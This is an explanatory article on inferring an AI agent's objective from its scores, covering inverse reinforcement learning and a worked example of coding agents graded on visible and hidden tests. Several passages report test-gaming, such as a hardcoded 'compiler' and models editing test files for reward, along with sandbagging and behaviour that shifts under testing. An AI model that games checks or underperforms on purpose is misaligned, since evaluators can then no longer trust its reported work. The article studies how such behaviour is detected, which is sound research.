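# Inferring an Agent's Objective from the Metrics on Which It Over- and Underperforms

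## Scores, objectives and the gap between them

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Observers can score an agent's choices on many measures, and the scores are usually uneven. A salesperson, for example, may sell a great deal but keep few customers. Observers can try to infer the agent's objective from such a pattern. Economists have done this with consumers since at least the 1940s, on the view that people's choices show what they prefer, and they call the approach revealed preference. AI researchers adopted the idea to teach machines what people want. They now also use it to study AI systems themselves, because knowing what a system was rewarded for in training doesn't tell its makers what it learned to pursue.

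### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a coding agent, a program that writes and repairs software, works through many tasks. On each task, it must submit one of exactly two patches (proposed changes to the code). The agent can see one set of tests, and V denotes passing these visible tests. The evaluator withholds a second set, which measures whether the code really works, and H denotes passing these hidden tests. On 70% of tasks, one patch passes both sets and the other fails both. On the remaining 30%, one patch passes only the visible tests and the other passes only the hidden tests. These tasks are conflict cases, situations in which two candidate objectives are best served by different actions.

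On ordinary tasks, Agent 1 picks the patch that passes everything 98% of the time. In conflict cases, it picks the V patch 92% of the time. Agent 2 picks the H-passing patch 71% of the time, regardless of the task.

| | Score on V | Score on H |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.92 = 96.2% | 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.08 = 71.0% |
| Agent 2 | 0.70 × 0.71 + 0.30 × 0.29 = 58.4% | 0.70 × 0.71 + 0.30 × 0.71 = 71.0% |

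An evaluator who records only H sees that both agents score 71.0% and cannot tell them apart. The difference between them matters when the mix of tasks changes. If every task were a conflict case and the agents kept to their habits, Agent 1 would fall to 8% on H while Agent 2 stayed at 71%. With no conflict cases, Agent 1 would rise to 98%. Recording V as well separates the agents. An evaluator who knows the 70/30 split can recover both of Agent 1's habits from its two scores, since they give two equations in two unknowns. Inverse reinforcement learning (computing a reward function that would explain observed behaviour) can then turn those habits into weights on V and H.

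The example simplifies something researchers now measure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to a whole operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature on its own, while the hidden tests combine the same features, as in a database query that has to join two tables, group the rows and filter them. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. Nearly every agent came close to a perfect visible score, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. By the same measure, Agent 1 has a gap of 25.2 points and Agent 2 has a gap of −12.6.

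### The basic terms

A metric is any quantity on which an observer can score behaviour. V and H are both metrics, and so are the running time of the code and the number of lines in it. The agent need not care about any of them. Its objective is the quantity it actually acts to raise, whether or not anyone records it.

*ISO-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks in which coding agents try to speed up the software that runs AI models, scores results and intent separately. It measures the speed that each patch achieves, and has a language model compare the patch with a human engineer's solution to judge whether the agent was working on the right bottleneck. An agent that gains speed while working on the wrong code has a "Lucky Win", and one that finds the right code but gains no speed has "Good Intent, Bad Execution". A score based only on speed would count a Lucky Win as a success. The judgement of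 intent is itself an inference from where the agent made its changes.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. Two numbers, 98% and 92%, fully describe Agent 1's policy. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, for example 1 to a patch that passes the visible tests and 0 to a patch that fails them. Researchers use reward functions both to train a policy and to represent what a finished policy pursues, and these two uses are easy to confuse.

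A proxy is a metric that usually moves with another quantity someone cares about but can stop doing so. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines the term precisely using a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. By this definition, average vehicle speed is a proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated among ordinary drivers.

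To apply the definition to the two patches, suppose the base policy picks at random. V and H then pass together on 35% of picks, fail together on 35% and split on 30%, which gives a correlation of 0.4. Under Agent 1's policy the correlation drops to about 0.03, because almost everything Agent 1 submits passes V, so passing V barely helps predict whether a patch passes H. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this breakdown when an agent optimizes a proxy. But with random picking as the base policy, Agent 1 does not meet their definition of reward hacking (raising a proxy at the expense of the real aim). They require the true reward to end up lower than under the base policy, and Agent 1 passes H 71.0% of the time, well above the 50% that random picking achieves.

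Agents also make mistakes, and anyone who reasons from choices to objectives has to allow for them. The usual way in AI research, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is to assume that the probability of a choice c follows the rule

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, that is, how much of the objective the agent can expect from it. The number β is the rationality parameter. At zero the agent picks at random, and as β goes to infinity it always picks the best option. With two patches worth 1 and 0, a β of 1 yields the better patch 73% of the time and a β of 3 yields it 95% of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule too simple for people, whose errors are often systematic: the same person may choose differently when someone words the same options differently, and a larger or smaller β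 cannot represent that.

### Why "over" and "under" need two baselines

Both agents score 71.0% on H. Exactly one of the two patches passes H, so choosing at random would score 50%, and both agents beat that by 21 percentage points. Whether either agent is underperforming depends on what it could have achieved. Agent 2 is underperforming badly if it could reach 95% by using everything it knows, but not if 71% is its limit.

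*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) combines both baselines in one ratio. The numerator is the agent's score minus the score of random play, and the denominator is the best score the agent's abilities allow minus the score of random play. A ratio of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, 0 means it did no better than random play, and a negative ratio means it did worse. The same score on H gives Agent 2 a ratio of 21/45, or 0.47, if its ability is 95%, and a ratio of 1 if its ability is 71%.

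The human-normalized score for Atari video games, an older measure used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), has the same form as Everitt and colleagues' measure but uses a human expert's score in place of the agent's own ability. It is a sensible way to compare players across games with different point systems, though it cannot distinguish a weak player who is trying hard from a strong player who is making little effort.

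The difficulty is finding out what an agent could do. Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, whose heights the models could measure only roughly but as often as they liked. In a separate task, the researchers asked only for the height of one block and recorded the errors. They then simulated the towers that a model with those errors would build if it took the same care over every block, and compared these with the towers the models actually built. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, built shorter towers than the simulation predicted, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. This method also infers ability from behaviour, so a model that held back on the single block as well would appear to be doing its best.

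Without a baseline for an agent's ability, its failures are easy to misread. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the skill, not the goal. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues read any positive gap between visible and hidden test scores as gaming of the visible tests, because the specification demands everything the hidden tests check and a reference solution passes both sets. The reference solution shows that the task is possible, but not that a given agent could have done it. Weaker models showed larger gaps, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. An inability to make many parts work together would produce both patterns. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) say in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden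 ones is not by itself evidence of hacking, since ordinary errors have the same result. Some *SpecBench* failures are clearly gaming, however, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

Chance is also a useful baseline, because scoring well below it takes skill. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who answered "I do not know" even to single-digit sums. Tsuji laid out two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who could not tell would get ten wrong in a row about once in a thousand attempts. Tsuji also varied which side the right answer was on and whether it had more or fewer coins, so the suspect could not have produced this result just by pointing at the set with more coins.

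The same precaution is missing for Agent 1, which scores 8% on H in conflict cases, far below the 50% expected by chance. Its choices in those cases certainly follow something that runs opposite to H, but that could be V. Agent 1 could therefore score this way without knowing which patch really works.

A score at chance is harder to interpret than a score below it. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that many people who feign an impairment deliberately answer at random, so the test misses them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to do badly drifted towards answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that none of the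 pilot's 12 experimental cells fell significantly below chance.

Chance is also too low a baseline for calling a score high when the agent is pursuing something else. An agent that pursued only V and never made a mistake would score 70% on H, because the two metrics agree on 70% of tasks. Agent 1's overperformance on H, at 71.0%, is one point when measured from that 70%, compared with 21 points when measured from chance.

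### The objective in training and the objective acquired

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a policy by trial and error, making actions that earned reward more likely. These adjustments happen between choices, and the finished system normally has no access to the reward when it acts. The trainers' reward function and the trained policy's objective are therefore separate, and can differ even when the policy scores very well in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which earned the same training scores as seeking the coin would have.

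*Countdown-Code* provides a more recent example. Khalifa and colleagues rewarded eight language models for passing a test on arithmetic puzzles but left the test file editable, so a model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. Two models learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then took models that had not cheated, trained them on some 15,600 worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, and repeated the experiment. Most of them now cheated to some degree, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. The reward was the same both times, so it cannot explain the difference. The six models that did not cheat in the first experiment may just never have discovered how, so their behavior does not show that their objective was to solve the puzzles.

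The two-patch case requires distinguishing what the developers want (presumably H), what they rewarded in training (perhaps V) and what aim the agent acquired. Agent 1 may have acquired the aim of passing visible tests. Or it may be reward-seeking, which Højmark and colleagues define as conditioning behaviour on what one believes the grader rewards. In that case, it would switch to H on learning that the grader had switched. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing the grader's judgement and a model pursuing the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They may behave differently when it does not. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that motives matter because near-identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment.

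### Four positions

Researchers disagree about how far anyone can get from the scores to the objective.

Inverse reinforcement learning is based on the assumption that behaviour reveals an agent's objective if the observer has a model of how the agent chooses. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies this method to language models and computes a range of plausible reward functions, whereas earlier work looked for a single best one.

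Others hold that no amount of behavioural evidence is enough on its own to determine an agent's objective. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that even favouring simple explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as that a person is acting to frustrate their own wishes. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that can tell when someone is testing them.

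A third group relies on experiments that put objectives in conflict. Højmark and colleagues train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader and the developers want, then check whether the copies' behaviour follows the grader's wishes or the developers'.

An agent may not have a single objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. One hypothesis in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is that reward produces a collection of context-specific habits of thought in an AI system.

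## Inverse reinforcement learning: finding the objective that explains the behaviour

Agents with different objectives make different choices, so an agent's choices are evidence of its objective. For example, a taxi driver takes the toll road to save time or avoids it to save money. An observer who knows which roads were open, what each one cost and how reliably the driver picks the better option can rule out objectives that do not fit the routes the driver took. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes this kind of inference by calculation.

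Copying an agent's behaviour is simpler than inferring its objective, but it helps little in circumstances the agent never faced. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car cannot drive on a highway by repeating a human driver's exact path, because the traffic is different each time. A reward function still applies when the traffic changes. They also compared the two approaches on a simulated 128-by-128 grid in which a few regions carried a reward. A learner that inferred the reward came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while learners that copied the expert's moves needed far more.

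### Markov decision processes

IRL needs a formal description of what the agent could have done instead, usually a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward two steps away counts γ² times as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Rawat and Rust (2026) use this framework in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to compare IRL with its counterpart in economics.

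Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from a policy or a record of choices, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a policy given the reward function.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy the best one available. Suppose that there are finitely many states, that each state has its own reward, and that the agent never makes a mistake. Let a1 stand for whatever action the agent takes in each state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

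(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0

Here R is a column of rewards, one for each state. P_a1 is a table whose rows give, for each state, the probabilities of the possible next states if the agent takes its usual action. P_a is the corresponding table for the alternative action, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and γ is the discount factor. The inequality must hold in every row, and so for every state.

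In the formula, the product (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R gives the long-run value of each state to an agent that keeps to its policy. It expands to R + γP_a1 R + γ²P_a1² R and so on, which is the reward now plus the discounted reward expected at each later step. Multiplying this by P_a1 − P_a gives the expected value of the next state under the usual action, minus the expected value under the alternative. If that difference is never negative, the agent cannot gain by deviating.

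A driver can wait at a station, where an hour brings a reward of 0. One action takes the driver from the station to an airport queue, which costs c for an hour, then to the airport rank, which earns r an hour, and then keeps the driver there. The other action returns the driver to the station from anywhere. The driver always takes the first. If γ is 0.9, staying at the rank forever is worth 10r, so joining the queue is worth 9r − c, and the condition reduces to c ≤ 9r. Although the driver loses c in the queue, the choice to join it implies that an hour at the rank is worth at least c/9. If the driver were less patient, with a γ of 0.5, the same behaviour would imply that an hour at the rank is worth at least c.

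The condition limits the possible rewards but doesn't identify a single one, and a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule of thumb, choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the others. This made the search a linear programming problem, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classes it as inverse optimization, which infers an unknown objective from a known decision.

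Perfect choice is a strong assumption. If a driver went back to the station just once by mistake, the condition would imply that the driver was indifferent between the two actions, so c would have to equal 9r exactly.

### Average scores as evidence about weights

Abbeel and Ng brought the problem closer to an evaluator's table of scores. They described each state by a list of features φ, measurements such as which lane a car is in, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ. The value of a policy π is then θ·μ(π), where

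μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

and s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the agent passes through. They call μ the policy's feature expectations. The features are metrics, and μ is the agent's average score on each of them, with early moments counting for more.

Two policies with the same average scores are therefore equally good under every possible set of weights. Anyone who wants to match an expert can match the expert's scores without ever learning what the expert cares about. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does this in a loop:

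1. Start with any policy and compute its average scores.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.
4. Repeat until no weights give the expert more than a negligible margin.

To test whether the algorithm could mimic different driving styles, one author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car moved faster than all the other traffic, so it would hit cars unless the driver steered around them. The learned driving resembled the demonstration in every case. Abbeel and Ng also reported the weights behind each imitation. Four of the styles are shown below, with scores and weights on a scale set by the algorithm.

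| Driving style | Collision score | Inferred weight on collisions | Inferred weight on the middle lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | −0.0767 | 0.0078 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.2340 | 0.0487 |
| Drive off the road, return to hit cars in the right lane | 0.0600 | 0.1079 | −0.0666 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0094 | 0.8126 |

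The last two drivers collided equally often, but the algorithm gave collisions more than eleven times as much weight for the driver who was trying to hit other cars. It could do so because their other scores differed. The driver who ignored other cars spent all of the time in the middle lane, and a preference for that lane explains the crashes. A whole pattern of scores can therefore separate an aim from a side effect. The example doesn't prove that the weights were right, because Abbeel and Ng had no true reward function to compare them with. Their guarantee covers only the learned policy's performance, and they remark that the weights "generally make intuitive sense".

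### Allowing for mistakes

Real agents slip. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by computing a probability for every candidate reward function instead of selecting one. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible the observer found each reward function before seeing the agent's choices. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that reward would have made the observed choices. For a single choice it is proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses perfectly afterwards, and β is the rationality parameter. A single choice that is suboptimal under a reward function therefore makes that function somewhat less probable but does not rule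 it out.

There are too many reward functions to score one by one, so the algorithm samples them using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its probability. The samples show how widely the plausible objectives vary.

The prior can strongly affect the inferred reward function when data are scarce, and a method still relies on one even if its description doesn't mention it. For example, Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's rule of thumb gives the most probable reward function under a prior in which most states probably carry little or no reward.

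### Maximum entropy

Matching average scores also leaves the agent's behaviour ambiguous, because many ways of behaving produce the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this ambiguity with a principle from statistical physics. They chose the probability distribution over behaviour that has the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, while still reproducing the agent's average scores. Any other choice would attribute preferences to the agent that the scores give no evidence for.

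When actions have certain outcomes, the result is a simple formula for the probability of a trajectory ζ, a whole sequence of states and actions:

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here f(ζ) lists the trajectory's total score on each metric, and θ lists the weights. Dividing by Z(θ), the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each additional unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable.

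The remaining task is to find the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. The direction in which to adjust them, the gradient, turns out to be

observed average scores − predicted average scores

This leads to the following procedure:

1. Guess the weights.
2. Work backwards from the possible end points to find how probable each action is in each state.
3. Work forwards from the starting point to find how often the agent would visit each state, and so what it would score on each metric.
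4. Raise the weight on any metric where the agent scored higher than predicted, and lower it where the agent scored lower.
5. Repeat until the predicted scores match the observed ones.

When each action has a certain outcome, the adjustments cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one. The procedure infers the objective's weights directly from a pattern of over- and underperformance. It compares each score with what an agent pursuing the currently estimated objective would achieve, rather than with a baseline set by chance or ability, and this comparison point changes as the estimate improves.

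Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, tracking their cabs for 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 metrics, including the miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. After learning weights from a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points. The predicted routes matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The learned weights also raised the share of trips with at least 90% overlap from 43.1% to 53.0%. So the weights captured something about drivers beyond a preference for speed, although the fastest route already matched most of the distance.

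They also compared their model with the choice rule used in Bayesian IRL, which spreads probability over actions one junction at a time. Suppose two roads leave a junction and one later forks, giving three equally good routes to the destination. The junction-by-junction rule gives the unforked route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while the maximum entropy model gives each route a third. An observer using the first rule who saw drivers take the three routes equally often would wrongly conclude that they dislike the unforked one. The choice of model made little practical difference on the taxi data, where the junction-by-junction model's most likely routes overlapped the drivers' routes by 77.3%.

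The 2008 formula is only an approximation when the outcomes of actions are uncertain, and it tends to attribute good luck to the agent's choices. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, removes this bias by counting only the randomness in the agent's own decisions.

### Weights for the two coding agents

The two coding agents make a simple case because every task is a single choice between two patches, so there are no later states to plan for and each trajectory is one patch. The evaluator knows each agent's score on V (the visible tests) and H (the hidden tests), and that the patches conflict on 30% of tasks.

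Let p be the rate at which an agent picks the patch that passes everything on ordinary tasks, and let q be the rate at which it picks the V patch in conflict cases. Then

score on V = 0.7p + 0.3q
score on H = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − q)

Agent 1 scores 0.962 and 0.710. Adding the equations gives 1.4p + 0.3 = 1.672, so p is 0.98. Subtracting them gives 0.6q − 0.3 = 0.252, so q is 0.92. For Agent 2, which scores 0.584 and 0.710, the same steps give p = 0.71 and q = 0.29.

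The maximum entropy model can be used to turn these rates into weights. In this model, the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) of choosing one patch over another equals the difference in their rewards. On ordinary tasks, the better patch passes both sets of tests and the other passes neither, so the log-odds of choosing the better patch equal θ_V + θ_H. In conflict cases, the log-odds of choosing the V patch equal θ_V − θ_H. The weight on V is half the sum of these two log-odds, and the weight on H is half the result of subtracting the second from the first.

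| | Log-odds on ordinary tasks | Log-odds of the V patch in conflict cases | Weight on V | Weight on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 | ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.44 | 3.17 | 0.72 |
| Agent 2 | ln(0.71/0.29) = 0.90 | ln(0.29/0.71) = −0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The two agents have the same score on H but very different weights. Agent 1 acts as though passing the visible tests matters more than four times as much as passing the hidden ones, while Agent 2 acts as though the visible tests don't matter.

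The gradient procedure reaches the same weights. It starts with both weights at zero, where the model predicts random picking and a score of 50% on each metric. Agent 1 scores 46.2 points above that on V and 21.0 points above it on H, so the first adjustment raises both weights. But the weight on V accounts for most of the excess on H. A weight of 3.23 on V alone reproduces Agent 1's 96.2% on V and also predicts 68.5% on H, because the two sets of tests usually agree. Only the remaining 2.5 points on H are evidence of any weight on H.

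Agent 2 starts 8.4 points above chance on V, so its weight on V also rises at first. But a weight of 0.90 on H alone predicts a V score of exactly 58.4%, so the weight on V falls back to zero. Pursuing H accounts for all of Agent 2's above-chance score on V.

Unlike choice rates alone, the weights also predict choices that nobody has observed. Suppose one patch passes only the visible tests and the other passes no tests. The weights predict that Agent 1 will choose the first patch 96% of the time and Agent 2 will choose it 50% of the time. If the first patch instead passes only the hidden tests, the predictions are 67% for Agent 1 and 71% for Agent 2. An evaluator could check these predictions by building such tasks.

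These weights were calculated as if the scores were exact. With 1,000 tasks and a prior that favours no weight over another, a Bayesian calculation would put Agent 1's weight on H between about 0.39 and 1.06 with 95% probability. With 100 tasks, Agent 1 would fail only one or two ordinary tasks, and the evaluator could not tell whether its weight on H differed from zero.

### What the calculation assumes

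In addition to the scores, the evaluator had to know the 70/30 split and that each task offered exactly two patches. Without the split, the evaluator would have only two scores to solve for three unknowns.

It also assumed that each agent's reward depends only on V and H, and that their contributions add. If Agent 1 also favoured short patches, and the V patch were usually the shorter one, some of the weight on V would reflect that preference instead.

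Each weight also combines how much the agent cares about a metric with how reliably it chooses the options it prefers. An agent that cared half as much about both metrics but had twice the rationality parameter would behave identically. The ratio of 3.17 to 0.72 therefore indicates how much Agent 1 cares about one metric relative to the other, but comparing 0.72 with Agent 2's 0.90 does not show which agent cares more about the hidden tests.

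Reliability also has to be the same on every kind of task. Agent 1's entire estimated weight on H comes from the gap between its 98% on ordinary tasks and its 92% in conflict cases. If conflict cases involve longer and more confusing code, an agent that cares only about V could show the same gap because it makes more mistakes on them.

The most doubtful assumption here is that the agents know what each patch will do, even though they cannot see the hidden tests. A low weight on H may mean either that Agent 1 doesn't care whether the code works or that it cares but can't tell which patch works, and the formula gives 0.72 in both cases.

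### The same calculation in economics

Economists reached nearly the same mathematics from a different starting point, more than a decade before IRL. In 1973 Daniel McFadden published a statistical model of one-off choices between distinct options, and in 1987 John Rust extended it to sequences of choices, an approach called dynamic discrete choice.

In the economists' model, an agent always picks the best option, but its choices look random to an observer because each option carries an extra gain or loss that only the agent can see. If these gains and losses follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities have exactly the exponential form that Ziebart and colleagues derived from entropy. Rawat and Rust show that the models are also nearly identical for sequences of choices.

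The two traditions interpret the randomness in an agent's choices differently. Agent 1 picks the H patch in 8% of conflict cases. Bayesian IRL treats these choices as errors, while a dynamic discrete choice model treats them as correct choices made for reasons the evaluator did not record, such as a patch being easier to read. Both interpretations give the same weights, so the weights cannot show which is true. Rawat and Rust doubt the literal reading of maximum entropy IRL, in which the agent values randomness for its own sake, because it is unclear why anyone would.

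The step from choice rates to weights also has a general form in this literature:

ln(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q again measures the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, this time allowing for the private gains still to come. With the coding agents nothing follows, so the log-odds give differences in reward directly. In a longer decision problem, the observer has to subtract the value of the future. For that they need the transition probabilities, the discount factor and, usually, one action in each state whose reward they already know.

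Economists usually also assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. Choices depend on both beliefs and rewards, so an observer who wants to infer one must know or assume the other. In a 2025 study of professional tennis players, which Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers instead assumed that a server wants to win the game and inferred what the players believed about where to serve. They attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs.

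Some of the best evidence that the approach works comes from field experiments. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model of preferences using only an experiment's control group, and the model accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. This is a demanding test because the control group's data included no responses to the treatment. However, it tests the model's rewards, beliefs and choice rule together, and the model can predict well in one new situation even if some of these are wrong.

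### What newer methods add

The original maximum entropy algorithm needs a list of every state and the probability of every transition. This works for a map of Pittsburgh but not for video images or a robot's joint movements. Guided Cost Learning (2016) replaced the hand-written list of metrics with a neural network that learns its own features, and estimated the predicted scores from sampled behaviour instead of computing them exactly.

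Adversarial methods don't need transition probabilities. A network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's, while the learner is trained to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's. In the simplest version, the network's output serves as the reward, but this output mixes the expert's objective with the particular environment in which the expert acted. Adversarial IRL, introduced in 2018, splits the output into a reward term and a term for the value of future states. Both methods were tested on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had two legs disabled after the initial training. The behaviour learned by the simpler method then failed completely, while the reward recovered by adversarial IRL allowed the disabled ant to learn a new way of crawling. The proof that the split isolates the true reward applies only when the environment is deterministic and the reward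 depends on the state alone.

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Lee, Sudhir and Wang applied adversarial IRL to people reading serialized fiction, with the text of the chapters as part of the state. They separated enjoyment of the current chapter from anticipation of later ones by fixing the reward for quitting at zero.

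Bayesian methods now also need less computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampling algorithm that does much less work at each step than its predecessors and can handle continuous states.

A reward function with 360 million parameters can predict routes well, but nobody can read it as a set of weights on named metrics, which makes it hard to work out what the agent is after. One remedy is to train a small model with readable weights to imitate the large model's choices, as Liang and colleagues did with travel data in 2025. The readable weights describe the large model, so they are accurate about the travellers only to the extent that both models are.

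Better data can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study what observers gain from watching an agent pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. But more computing cannot correct a wrong model of how the agent chooses, and progress on that problem has been slow. Rawat and Rust point out that the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess, so people cannot be the perfect optimizers that much of this work assumes. They find relatively little research on inferring the rewards of agents with limited ability, or on telling whether such agents fail because they cannot work out the best action or because they hold false beliefs.

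## Comparing candidate objectives by how well they predict choices

An observer who already has a few objectives in mind can use a simpler method than inverse reinforcement learning. The observer works out what an agent with each objective would have chosen, then compares these predictions with the agent's actual choices. For instance, the evaluator of the two coding agents may only want to know whether V or H better predicts which patch an agent submits. If no candidate predicts the choices well, the observer has no good reason to attribute any of them to the agent.

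### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) makes successful prediction the test of whether a system has goals. He describes several strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. This works for people, most animals, and even a chess computer, which an observer can predict won't take a knight if that would lose it a rook.

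Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires, whether or not anyone has found them inside it. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies the same test to every system, "whatever its innards".

The strategy's weakness is that it works on almost anything. Dennett extends it to thermostats, and even to lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting the best way to the ground. If assuming that lightning wants to reach the ground predicts no more than ordinary physics does, the goal adds nothing. A useful test therefore has to measure how much assuming a goal improves prediction over a specified alternative.

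### How people infer goals

People seem to infer goals from behaviour by much the same calculation as Bayesian IRL. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. In the first experiment, each animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and 16 participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 participants saw a longer path and rated how likely each goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched up to four complete paths and judged which of two routes the same dot would take from a new starting place.

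The researchers compared these ratings with four models. Three assume that the dot usually takes efficient steps towards its goal, and infer the goal from those steps as Bayesian IRL does. They differ in the goals they allow. The fourth is a rule of thumb that uses only the dot's latest move. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' ratings.

| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
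|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model because in most animations the dot simply headed for its goal. Their predictions diverged when the dot went around a wall that had a gap. Because the dot had passed up the gap, which was the quicker way to B, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where the latest moves suited both equally well. The rule of thumb rated A and B about the same.

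The third experiment dealt with a problem that affects every method of this kind. An observer can explain any path perfectly by supposing enough stops along the way, so the most complicated goal always fits best. Bayes' rule counteracts this if the prior gives complicated goals a lower probability. The observer should then infer a stop only when it explains a detour that would otherwise be a large coincidence. Participants likewise inferred a stop when the dot went far out of its way, and they grew more confident when it passed through the same square from several starting places.

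High correlations show that the models describe how people attribute goals, not that people attribute them correctly. The experimenters drew the paths, so the dots had no real goals against which to check participants' answers. They also told participants beforehand that the dots were intelligent aliens, so participants did not have to decide whether the dots had goals.

### Agents and devices

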